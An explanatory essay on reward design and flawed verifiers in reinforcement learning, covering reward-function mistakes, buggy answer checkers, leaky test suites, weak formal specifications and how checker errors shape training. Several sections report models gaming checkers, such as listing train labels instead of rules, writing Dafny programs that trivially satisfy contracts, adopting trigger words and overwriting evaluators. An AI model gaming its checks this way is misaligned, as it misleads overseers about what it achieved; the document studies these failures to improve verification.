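In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, write a reward function for an agent in a very simple world, a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty.

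The reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A correct reward function was 1 whenever the agent wasn't hungry and 0 otherwise, and all the available learning algorithms could learn from it. Nevertheless, 97% of participants added hints of their own, and 53% submitted a reward function whose best policy was not the one they wanted in at least some layouts of the grid.

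One participant chose these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The participant chose these rewards by asking which state was best and which was worst. They seem reasonable as a ranking of situations, but a learning algorithm maximizes total reward over time, and the best policy under these numbers is to drink forever. An agent standing at the water can drink continually and collect 0.3 at nearly every step. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has only about a 39% chance (0.9<sup>9</sup>) of getting there before it becomes thirsty. Once it is both hungry and thirsty, it loses a full point per step until it gets back to the water.

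About 83% of participants judged states one at a time in this way, while 30% remarked on how rewards add up. Testing didn't reliably expose the mistake, because the layout changed at random each time a participant trained an agent, and a flawed function could work in some layouts. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the submitted functions worked, but only 47% worked when food and water were in opposite corners.

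Participants also tuned their rewards to the algorithm they were using. Of the 22 whose work allowed the comparison, 15 had tried and abandoned a reward function that clearly outperformed their final choice under at least one standard algorithm. In a separate experiment by Booth and colleagues, one algorithm kept the agent fed for about 232,000 steps over the whole of training, while another using the same reward function kept it fed for 107. When a designer adjusts a reward until training goes well, the result therefore depends partly on the algorithm.

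These errors came from treating a reward as a grade for the present moment and from adding unnecessary hints. Better training and tools could prevent both. Open texture was not a cause, since "not hungry" had an exact meaning in the grid. The study used only one toy task, though, and each participant had about an hour.

People without AI expertise do less badly than one might expect. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) showed 15 people videos of a robot's behaviour and asked them to specify it as a goal and as a reward. A goal was a list of facts that should be true at the end. A reward was a table of points for taking particular actions while particular facts were true. Participants got the reward right 47% of the time and the goal right only 18% of the time. Their goals tended to include facts that were true only midway, such as the robot holding a suitcase it later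 put down, which made the goals impossible to achieve.

The advantage for rewards disappeared when the videos also showed which facts had stopped being true. With these videos, five new participants got 73% of goals and 67% of rewards right. In the main study, rewards took nearly twice as long to write as goals (149 seconds versus 82), and 87% of participants found goals easier.

The researchers did some of the hardest work for these participants by giving them six or seven facts to choose from in each task and a video of exactly the behaviour they had to specify. The designers of the table-clearing robot, by contrast, had to think of the slow eater themselves. The study is good evidence that ordinary people can express a known behaviour in points, but it didn't test whether they can foresee unusual cases.

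### When a language model writes the code

A designer can now ask a language model, which has been trained on a great deal of text about dinner tables, to write the reward function. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes some of the systems that do this. In one called L2R, a language model drafts a template from a description of the task and then fills in its weights and thresholds. Others, such as Eureka, write complete reward programs, train agents on them and have the model revise the code based on the results.

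*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, compares this to compiling a verbal description into a program. It says the description must compile, run, and accurately reflect the original intent. A computer can check the first two requirements within seconds. The third is harder to check, and designers' instructions to the model don't always mention it. The system prompt for *MLREF* (2026) asks for a reward function that will help the agent learn the described task and run on the designers' software. It doesn't ask the model to look for cases the rule would score wrongly, although that instruction would be easy to add.

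Srivastava, Wang and colleagues measured the third requirement separately in *ROSETTA*. People watched a simulated robot arm and said in their own words what they wanted changed. One language model identified what each remark referred to and planned the stages of the task, and a second wrote the code. For example, someone might ask "can it start further back?" and then say "no, get it to the center". The system had to identify "it" as the ball and interpret "no" as rejecting the robot's performance but not its goal. It also had to keep the earlier request that the ball start further back.

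Over 116 such requests, the trained robots met the code's own criterion for success 87% of the time on average, and people were more satisfied than before with 86% of the results. These are good figures for GPT-4o and o1-mini, which are now old models. But people's favourite policy was the one with the highest success rate in only 66% of cases.

When a request was oddly phrased, the system sometimes returned the previous reward function almost unchanged. The robot then performed very well by the old criterion, which was not what the person had just asked for. In another case, a person wanted the robot to push a ball to a spot beside a bin instead of picking it up. The most successful policies picked it up anyway, because the reward for reaching the target outweighed the penalty for opening the gripper. The person preferred a policy that pushed the ball weakly and never reached the target,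 so choosing by success rate alone would have selected the wrong policy.

Newer systems mostly try to make the code easier to write and repair. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) argues that writing one reward for a whole task produces complicated functions that need human feedback or a long search, so it divides the task into short subtasks with simpler rewards. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) notes that the model is usually given the results of training but not the incentive that caused a failure, so its method adds measurements of those incentives. The measurements should help with mistakes like the endless drinking in the grid world, where the numbers are wrong. It is less clear that they help when training goes smoothly toward the wrong goal.

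A language model asked to write a rule for clearing the table would probably account for broken plates without being told to, and perhaps for the slow eater too. That could save the designers several rounds of patching. But the model applies common sense only while writing the rule. When one of ROSETTA's users complained that the robot was "way too fast", the model wrote a rule that subtracts 0.5 points whenever a speed reading exceeds 0.02. The limit may have been sensible for that user's scene, but the finished program will also apply it to a robot carrying a cushion or catching a glass as it rolls off the table.

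The same gap exists in rewards for training language models. In *RLAR* (2026), a coding agent writes rule-based scoring tools with names such as "Novelty" and "No_Unsupported_Claims". The agent presumably understands fairly well what an unsupported claim is, but the tool checks only for whatever computable sign of one the agent wrote into it. To apply the agent's understanding to each new response, designers would have to call a language model every time they compute a reward.

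## Where exact checkers give the wrong answer

Designers can avoid everyday concepts by training language models on tasks with exact standards of correctness, such as mathematics, programming, logic puzzles and formal proof. A numerical answer, for example, must equal the one in the answer key. But a program has to determine from the model's text whether the response meets the standard, and such programs make mistakes in all four domains, for different reasons.

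### Matching an answer to a key

The checker that rejected "0.5" in the coin question only compared characters. More careful checkers work in stages. *Entropy Regularization* (2026), a paper on training language models, describes a typical procedure.

1. Extraction: the program looks for the last expression inside a `\boxed{}` command, which models commonly put around their final answers. If it finds none, it looks for a phrase such as "the final answer is".
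2. Normalization: it strips units, currency symbols and similar decoration from both answers, and rewrites fractions and roots in a standard form. If the results match, the response passes.
3. Numeric comparison: if both answers are numbers, they may differ by at most a millionth.
4. Symbolic comparison: the program subtracts one expression from the other and simplifies. A result of zero is a pass. It gives up after five seconds, because some expressions take extremely long to simplify.

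The answer "0.5" passes at the numeric stage, and (x + 1)² matches x² + 2x + 1 at the symbolic stage. But mistakes can occur at every stage, starting with extraction. Some checkers take the last number in the response when they find no marked answer. If the key is 12 and a response breaks off after "there are 12 months in a year", such a checker gives it full marks. *Entropy Regularization* avoids this fallback because a number from the reasoning may happen to equal the key. Gupta and Joshi report that the choice of extraction method alone can shift scores on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

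Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured how often checkers reject a correct answer because of how it is written. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their value, such as adding a full stop or using a different command for the same fraction, so any rejection is certainly a mistake and nobody has to judge it. The audit covered four configurations and scored each one only on kinds of rewriting it is supposed to handle.

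| Configuration | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Text normalizer from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | Whitespace and punctuation |
| Text, then numbers, then SymPy | 87.3% | Crashes on unreduced fractions |
| math-verify, default settings | 79.9% | Whitespace and punctuation |
| math-verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | Whitespace and punctuation |

The last two rows show the same library with different settings, which gave different verdicts on half of the rewrites. Both rejected a correct answer of 1/2, written as a LaTeX fraction, when a full stop followed it. Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93% of failures under the default settings. These mistakes involve no deep mathematics, and most are easy to fix.

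The SymPy configuration accepted every equivalent rewrite it could read, and all its failures were crashes. If a crash earns no reward, it affects training the same way a rejection does, but the programmer has to fix the code that reads the answer rather than the code that compares it.

This configuration was also the only one to accept wrong whole numbers. Its numeric stage allows a relative difference of 10<sup>−4</sup>, or one part in ten thousand, so the permitted gap grows with the reference answer:

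- For a reference of 1,000, the gap is 0.1, so 1,001 fails.
- For a reference of 10,000, the gap is 1, so 10,001 passes.
- For a reference of 50,000, the gap is 5, so even 50,004 passes.

Xin found exactly this threshold. Among the answers it could parse, the checker accepted every off-by-one answer when the reference was 10,000 or more and none when it was smaller. The threshold isn't visible in the average acceptance rate across all reference sizes, which was 16%.

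The tolerance lets the checker accept rounded answers. For example, 0.33333 differs from one third by one part in 100,000, which passes here but would fail a tolerance of one millionth. However, a tolerance loose enough to accept rounded answers can also accept miscounts. Requiring whole numbers to match exactly and applying the tolerance only to decimals would remove most of the conflict. Whether a rounded decimal is good enough would still depend on what the question asked for.

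Xin's mix of rewrites differs from what real models produce, so the percentages in the table are not error rates in training. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 226,000 real responses that a widely used checker, Prime Verifier, had marked wrong, and asked two language models to judge each one. Both models considered 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct. The researchers read 200 of these and found that the models were wrong about only one. The most common cause of the checker's errors was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by differences in formatting and in notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other.

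The 38.5% is the share of rejections that were mistaken, not the share of correct answers that the checker rejected. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured the latter for three rule-based checkers in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, using responses from a strong open model. The checkers accepted only 86% of correct responses on average, though more than 99% of what they accepted was correct.

A checker can accept most correct responses and still be wrong about many of the responses it rejects. Suppose a model writes 1,000 responses, of which 800 are correct. A checker that misses 14% of the correct responses rejects 112 of them, along with the 200 wrong ones, so 36% of its 312 rejections are mistaken. As the model improves, it writes fewer wrong responses and this share rises, even if the checker gets no worse. But Huang and colleagues found that the checkers do get worse, because stronger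 models solve harder questions, whose answers tend to be more complicated. On general science questions, the checkers recognized fewer than 60% of correct responses.

Better normalization can't fix every error. Huang and colleagues give the examples of 0.5π against 90°, which are equal only if the question is about angles, and "3 hours" against "180 minutes". A checker given only the two answers lacks the context, though its designers could also give it the question.

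The answer key may also be wrong, and then even a perfect comparison gives the wrong reward. Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a set of graded steps from mathematical reasoning.

### Testing a program on a few inputs

Correct programs may look nothing alike, so comparing a model's code with a reference solution would reject too many correct programs. Unit tests avoid this problem by checking only what the code does. But they check only a handful of inputs, and the task usually concerns all of them, so an incorrect program can pass.

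Suppose a model has to write a program that recognizes leap years, and the tests cover 2023, 2024 and 2025. A program that accepts every year divisible by four passes, although it is wrong about 1900 and 2100. A program with the three expected answers hard-coded also passes. If the program has to work for 1,000 different years, there are 2<sup>1000</sup> possible patterns of yes and no. Each year tested only halves that number, so 2<sup>997</sup> patterns pass all three tests.

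Nearly all of those patterns are gibberish that no programmer would write, so the problem is smaller than it sounds. A single test for 1900 catches the most likely mistake, but somebody has to think of that test, just as the designers of the table-clearing robot had to think of the slow eater.

Popular test sets don't cover every case, so some wrong programs pass. Gupta and Joshi describe work that expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold, which lowered models' measured success rates by up to 19% to 29%, depending on how many attempts the model had. But added tests can also reject correct programs. When researchers extended the tests for MBPP, another set of small programming problems, and examined programs that passed the old tests but failed the new ones, only about half were actually wrong.

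### Tests borrowed from somebody else's fix

Writing good tests by hand for larger programming tasks is a lot of work, so benchmark builders take them from existing projects. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from open-source Python software. Each task consists of a bug report, the code before a human fixed the bug, and the tests that came with the fix. The model sees the report and the code but not the tests. Developers mainly use SWE-bench to measure models, but a training reward built from the same tests would contain the same errors.

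OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of the tasks.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests depended on details of the original repair. In one, they import a function called `get_annotation`, which the human developer created and the bug report never mentions. A model that fixes the bug but gives its function another name gets an import error and fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the task description left out. In one of these, the developer had fixed three problems with a function called `nthroot_mod` at once. The task describes only the last of the three, but the tests check them all.

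The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks OpenAI checked, which it picked because a good model kept failing them. It amounts to 82 flawed tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed. METR, an evaluation group, saw less of this problem when it asked project maintainers to review some patches that had failed the tests. The maintainers found valid fixes for only 1 of 27 issues, though 27 issues are too few to settle the rate.

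METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is mostly about the opposite error, where patches pass the tests but maintainers would reject them. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches written by AI agents, without knowing who had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of a set of human patches that the projects had merged years before.

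Some of the rejected patches didn't solve the reported problem or broke other code, so the tests had missed a real fault. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Those are specification errors, because the tests didn't cover style. METR also notes that newer models may do better, and that the agents had one attempt each, whereas human developers normally revise a patch after review.

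In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It later audited SWE-Bench Pro too, and in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Some tests were too strict and others too lax.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong about a Claude-assisted audit of 100 random tasks, describes a task whose tests were too lax. The task was to let users register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an email address.

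The same post describes tests that require a wrong answer. In a project called flipt, the operator "is not one of" mistakenly did the same thing as "is one of", and the tests contained the same mistake. For the statement "3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4", they require the result false, although the statement is true. A model has to reproduce the old bug instead of following the instructions to pass.

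Datacurve, a company with a competing benchmark, estimated how often SWE-Bench Pro's tests make each kind of error. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, it had a language model judge whether patches for 30 of the tasks worked. The tests rejected 24% of the patches the model judged correct and accepted 8.5% of those it judged wrong. Datacurve has an interest in the result, but OpenAI's audit also found both kinds of error.

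According to OpenAI, the tests are strict because a developer who submits a fix writes them to confirm that particular change. The developer has no reason to make them accept other solutions, because no other solution is tested until a benchmark builder collects the tests and gives the task to a model.

### Listing the labels instead of finding the rule

In SLR-Bench's logic puzzles, a model reads descriptions of trains and has to find a rule that distinguishes those going east from those going west. For example, if `train0` has a red car and goes east, while `train1` has a blue car and goes west, a good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car.

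Because the same rule can be written in many ways, the checker applies the model's rule to the trains in the puzzle and checks whether every train gets the right label, rather than comparing the rule with an answer key. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* that some models submitted only the labels, such as "`train0` goes east and `train1` goes west". This passes because both labels are right, but it isn't a rule, and nobody could use it to predict where a third train is going.

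OpenAI's small model GPT-5 nano listed labels on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles. It found a genuine rule for about 3% of them, so the label checker alone would have scored it at roughly 77%. GPT-5 mini, at its longest thinking setting, listed labels on 59. Sometimes the list was harder to spot. One answer from GPT-5 had the form of a rule, but its condition was that the train contained one of several individually named cars.

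Helff and colleagues detect these answers by renaming the trains and cars. They change `train0` to "t1" and its car to "c1", keep the colours and other properties, and apply the model's answer again. The rule about red cars still works, but a list that mentions `train0` fails because no train has that name any more.

They also trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps each, changing only the checker that supplied the reward. With the label checker, scores on the original and renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250 and then separated, ending 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero. This is much better evidence than the comparison between finished models. In that comparison, GPT-4o and other models presumably trained without RLVR never listed labels, but neither did one 32-billion-parameter model trained with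 it.

The repair only catches answers that rely on names. An answer could instead describe each eastbound train by the exact colours and lengths of its cars, so that the descriptions served as labels. It would still pass after the renaming as long as no westbound train matched one of the descriptions. Testing the rule on trains the model has never seen would catch most such answers.

### Proving the wrong statement

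Formal verification removes the problem of finite tests, because a proof covers every input. But Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches what somebody meant.

Even Lean's check of a proof can fail. A bug, fixed in version 4.20.0, let one command report success for a theorem that the kernel, the small core program that checks each step, had never properly checked. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) found at least three such "proofs" among those produced by the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

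Most of their paper concerns statements that don't match their intended meaning. They ran automatic checks on five widely used sets of Lean problems, in 13 versions, and got 4,833 warnings from about 10,000 statements. That count overstates the number of faults, because the versions overlap and a warning is not always a fault, but a program could certify the defect for 398 of the warnings. About half of these came from a single set that contained statements declared as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof.

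Many of the other warnings concerned arithmetic. On natural numbers in Lean, 2 − 3 is 0, because there are no negative natural numbers to return. Dividing by zero also gives 0. These conventions are convenient for people who write proofs, but they can change what an innocent-looking formula means:

- On paper, a − b + b always equals a. In Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 3 + 3 equals 3, so the statement is false and no prover can earn the reward.
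- On paper, no number x satisfies 1/x = 0. In Lean, x = 0 does.

A missing or badly worded assumption can also make an exact checker give the wrong answer. One problem in an earlier version of the CombiBench problem set concerned the smallest period of a repeating sequence. The translation assumed that no smaller number was a period. But shifting any sequence by zero places leaves it unchanged, so zero always counts as a period and the assumption contradicts itself. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover could "solve" the problem without doing any combinatorics.

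Faulty formal statements can lower or raise a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove. Two AI provers had solved none of them before the corrections; afterwards, one solved three and the other solved two. Success rates fell when the researchers tested provers on a version of another set in which people had repaired statements that were too weak. They also recount how Aristotle, a prover built by the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof of a formal version of Erdős Problem 124 that was weaker than the one Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the difference before then.

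In the programming language Dafny, a programmer writes a formal contract for what the code must do, and a verifier tries to prove that the code fulfils it on every permitted input. For an MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a model to write Dafny code and rewarded it mainly for passing this check. The reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1% of the maximum, but Tan read some of the successful programs and found that several contained hardly any code.

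In one task, about packing cowbells into boxes, the contract required only that the result be at least zero. The model wrote a program that always returns 0. The verifier correctly accepted the program because it satisfies the contract, even though it is useless for the task.

Another task was to compute the area of a farm that remains after some land has been used. The contract required the result to equal `RemainingFarmArea(a, b)`, and the prompt included the definition of that function, a × b − a − b + 1. The model's solution simply called the function. Unlike the cowbell program, this one gives the right answer for every farm. Whether it counts as a false positive depends on the purpose of the task. The solution is good enough for somebody who only needs a working program, but Tan wanted the model to learn how to derive an algorithm, and the reward did not teach it to do that.

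Tan inspected only a few logged examples, so it is unclear how much of the 58.1% came from such tasks. The remedy was a filter in which a language model rated how faithful, revealing and difficult each contract was. The filter kept 1,149 of the 2,334 tasks in a wider collection.

Weak contracts can also be hard to recognize. A plausible contract for finding the largest number in a list might require only a result no smaller than any number in the list, which permits the answer 100 for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) detects weak contracts by running a finished program, replacing its outputs with wrong ones such as 100, and counting how many the contract rules out. The method needs an existing program, and if that program has a bug, a contract that matches it perfectly will require the buggy behavior, as flipt's tests did.

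No comparable method checks whether a statement matches what a person had in mind. In *EconCSLib* (2026), a project that translates economics papers into Lean, this comparison is the main bottleneck and the most common source of errors. Its reviewers see the original theorem beside the Lean version and a translation of the Lean version back into ordinary mathematics, written by an AI without access to the paper.

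Tools that automatically compare formal statements can disagree widely about whether two statements are equivalent. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (2026) applied several tools to a set of pairs that were logically equivalent as wholes but arranged their assumptions and conclusions differently. One tool called 94% to 96% of the pairs equivalent, and another called 4% equivalent. Much of this disagreement is about what should count as equivalent. If logical equivalence is enough, then any two proven theorems count as the same, which is not what a reviewer means by a faithful translation.

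### Which way a checker errs

Gupta and Joshi found that a checker's type is a poor guide to whether it wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects. What the checker compares and who built it matter more, so a more rigorous type of checker won't necessarily make fewer errors.

Matching the answer key is close to a sufficient condition for a correct final answer. A response that matches is almost certainly right, but a right one may not match, so this kind of checker errs mostly by rejecting correct answers. Passing a set of fair tests, or giving every train its proper label, is a necessary condition. All correct work meets it, but the checker also accepts some incorrect work that meets it.

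Who writes a test matters because people add conditions without noticing. A fair test for leap years uses only the definition of a leap year, while the test that imports `get_annotation` also requires the name one developer chose. Both are unit tests, but the first can only err by accepting incorrect code, while the second mostly errs by rejecting correct code. Language models are not obviously better at writing tests. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, models wrote new tests to repair leaky ones, and 61.9% of the time the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

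A designer who knows which way a checker errs knows where to look for its mistakes. With an answer matcher, it makes sense to read a sample of rejected responses, as Xu and colleagues did. The sample should come from the responses that passed if the checker uses tests or contracts, because mistakes like the Dafny program that returned 0 pass the check.

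## Working out what an error will do in training

Most checkers have errors that nobody has time to fix, so designers need to estimate which ones matter. The simplest estimate uses two rates. The false-positive rate, ρ<sub>+</sub>, is the share of wrong responses that the checker accepts. The false-negative rate, ρ<sub>−</sub>, is the share of correct responses that it rejects. If the intended reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, then

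expected score = ρ<sub>+</sub> + (1 − ρ<sub>+</sub> − ρ<sub>−</sub>) × intended reward.

Suppose a checker accepts 5% of wrong responses and rejects 20% of correct ones. A wrong response scores 0.05 on average, and a correct one scores 0.80. The gap between the two averages, 0.75, is called Youden's index, or J.

The training method Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, so adding 0.05 to every score changes nothing. But narrowing the gap between correct and wrong responses weakens the training signal.

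Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived what J implies for an idealized version of GRPO:

- If J is positive, correct responses eventually take over, and the errors only slow this down. At J = 0.5 training needs roughly twice as many steps, so at 0.75 it would need about a third more.
- If J is zero, the checker accepts correct and wrong responses equally often, and the policy drifts without improving.
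- If J is negative, wrong responses earn more than correct ones, and training makes them more common until almost nothing else is left.

They also trained a model with 3 billion parameters on Python problems with randomly corrupted rewards. Its accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

J is negative only when a checker does worse than guessing. This is unlikely for a checker as a whole but can happen on single tasks. The flipt tests, for example, required an old bug, so they rejected every correct program. On that task ρ<sub>−</sub> is 1, so J equals −ρ<sub>+</sub>, which is negative if any wrong program passes.

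Even for random errors, J is only a rough guide. A checker that accepts 20% of wrong responses and rejects 5% of correct ones also has a J of 0.75, but false positives seem to do more harm than false negatives. Gupta and Joshi report that in Rad and colleagues' experiments at J = 0.3, accuracy reached 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. Correct rewards gave 20.8. Gupta and Joshi also describe a Llama model that collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although J was still 0.4.

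The oddest exception is a Qwen model that gained 21.4 points on a set of mathematics problems when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but the Qwen model could complete the text of more than half of those problems from their opening words, so it had probably seen many of them before.

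### How a rare trick takes over

More seriously, J treats the checker's errors as random, with every wrong response equally likely to pass. But the label checker for the train puzzles accepted a correct list of labels every time, and a policy can learn to write such lists.

Suppose honest attempts at a task are correct, and earn the reward, 10% of the time. A trick that appears in 0.1% of responses never gives a correct answer but always earns the reward. Each round of training multiplies every strategy's share of responses by its average reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. In the first round, before rescaling, the trick's share stays at 0.1% and the honest share shrinks from 99.9% to 9.99%. After rescaling, the trick makes up 0.1 / 10.09, or about 1%, of responses.

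| Round | Trick's share | Correct responses | Average reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1% | 10.0% | 0.10 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.9% | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 50% | 5.0% | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 91% | 0.9% | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The checker would have looked nearly perfect in an audit before training, with a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. Its code never changed, but training shifted the policy toward responses that the checker wrongly accepted.

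J stays positive in every round, so the simple theory predicts improvement throughout. The prediction fails here because training reinforces ways of responding, and honest attempts are correct only one time in ten. To be reinforced, the trick only has to earn more reward than honest attempts do on average.

Real training is slower and less tidy than this, but the comparison is fair. Rad and colleagues show that GRPO acts much like natural selection, in that responses with above-average reward become more common. As with the robot's latched bin, a strategy that the policy never tries can't become more common, however much reward it would get.

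The example keeps the success rate of honest attempts at 10%, but in practice it usually improves. If honest attempts already succeeded 90% of the time, the trick would need about 66 rounds to reach half of all responses, instead of three. The same loophole is therefore much more dangerous on hard tasks. Gupta and Joshi report a consistent finding from experiments in which a policy could overwrite its own evaluator. Early attempts at hacking failed and the policy moved away from hacking, but hacking later succeeded, most readily where honest work earned little reward.

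### Planting errors on purpose

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested how different kinds of error affect training. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can calculate the answers exactly, so the researchers always knew the intended reward. They started with a correct checker and added one error at a time. The table shows how often each model's first answer to a new problem was correct.

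| Error in the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, Qwen got about 21% right and OLMo about 16%. The "python" error therefore destroyed nearly all of that ability, while randomly accepting half of all wrong answers lowered scores by only a few points.

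When the word was "Certainly", the model opened its response with it and then did the sum as before. Soon nearly every response earned the reward, whether or not the answer was right. The scores in a group no longer differed, so the model stopped learning and its accuracy levelled off. When the word was "python", the model wrote Python code that nobody ran, made up an output, and gave that as its answer, rather than inserting the word into an ordinary solution. Training reinforced this whole habit, which produced wrong answers.

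To predict which triggers would do this, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's conditional advantage. They scored each response with the correct checker, compared its score with those of the others in its group, and averaged the result over all responses that contained the trigger. A positive value means those responses tend to score higher than the others in their groups.

They then trained one model for each of 51 three-word phrases. "Reason step by" and "let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.13 and −0.14, but the first appeared in 12.8% of responses at the start of training and the second in 5.9%. Rewarding the first left the model repeating its instructions and answering only 2% of problems correctly. The model rewarded for the second answered 89% correctly, about the same as with a correct checker, and never adopted the phrase. Frequent phrases with a positive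 conditional advantage, such as "to the result", mostly led to a plateau.

When the researchers started from a Qwen model that had already learned to follow instructions, it never wrote "python" during training, so the error in the checker had no effect.

How often a trick works also matters. When "python" earned the reward only half the time, the models didn't exploit it and training was only slightly slower than normal. At 80%, Qwen's accuracy began to collapse but started to recover after about 100 steps. The selection example suggests a reason. Honest work eventually succeeds about 86% of the time on this task, so it earns more reward on average than a trick that works half the time and slightly more than one that works 80%.

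Lowering a checker's error rate can even make the trained model less accurate. The checker that accepted answers near the right one allowed errors in both directions. Egashira and colleagues halved its tolerance by accepting near misses only when they were too high, or only when they were too low. The checker then made fewer errors at the start, but the models ended up less accurate, probably because the reward now pushed them consistently to one side.

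False negatives did much less damage because the models worked around them. When a checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to doing arithmetic in Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat certain English words that confused the language detector. Both still learned arithmetic, but later. If a checker rejects every correct answer in some subject, though, the model has no way around it and learns nothing about that subject.

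The same patterns appeared with three random seeds and in a model with 32 billion parameters. However, the researchers planted these errors by hand in one simple task, and a word that earns full marks on every question is unusually easy to exploit.

### Errors in a real test suite

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied existing errors in a checker people use. MBPP, the set of small programming problems, has about three tests per problem, and its extended version has about a hundred. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 problems for 400 steps, rewarding one with the original tests and the other with the extra tests, and repeated this with five random seeds.

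The copies trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward, so those tests made training look more successful than it was. On new problems scored with the extra tests, these copies were only 0.20 points behind, and Zhang puts the plausible upper limit of this gap at 0.75 points.

Harmless technicalities don't explain this, since about half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones were really wrong, as mentioned earlier. But the share of rewarded responses that were false positives did not grow during training. It didn't grow in 800-step runs with two other models either, although a modest rise could have gone undetected in one of those runs.

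Most of the wrong programs that earned rewards were similar to ones the models already wrote before training. The problem with the most such programs had 55, all different, so the model had not settled on one that passed the tests. Zhang concludes that the tests were accepting mistakes the model already made rather than teaching it new ones.

A likely reason for the difference from "python" is that these loopholes don't carry over from one problem to the next. A leap-year program that gets 1900 wrong may pass weak tests, but the same mistake won't help a program sort a list. Correct programs also pass the original tests, so when a correct program and a wrong one that passes appear in the same group, they get equal rewards, and training doesn't favor the wrong one.

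The result covers small models and short training runs. A more capable model might learn to exploit a gap that the weak tests share, such as the lack of any test with an empty list.

### Good enough, or destructive?

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on MBPP and randomly reversed some of the rewards. With up to 20% reversed, the model finished within one point of a model trained on correct rewards. At 30% it finished about two points behind, and at 40% and above it did much worse.

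In these runs, a reversal affected a whole group of responses, and the computer decided whether to apply one each time the problem came up. In the coin question, a reversal would turn +1, +1, −1 and −1 into −1, −1, +1 and +1. If this happens 20% of the time, the average push is still in the right direction, at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of its normal strength. That is also the value of J when both error rates are 20%. Reversing single responses did more damage, lowering performance by nearly four points at a rate of 10%, because it scrambles the comparisons within a group.

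The title is stronger than the experiments support. There were only 90 validation problems, and the uncertainty range at 20% noise includes a loss of almost three points. Plesner and colleagues also say they did not model persistent blind spots, which most real checkers have.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied errors that stay the same throughout training. They replaced the answer key for mathematics problems with wrong answers that the model itself had produced. Earlier researchers had done the same and found that models learned almost as well from a key that was supposedly 100% wrong, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of those "wrong" answers were correct. After they removed the correct answers, the model scored 8 to 10 points lower than one trained on a correct key, and no better than one rewarded only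 for putting its answer in a box.

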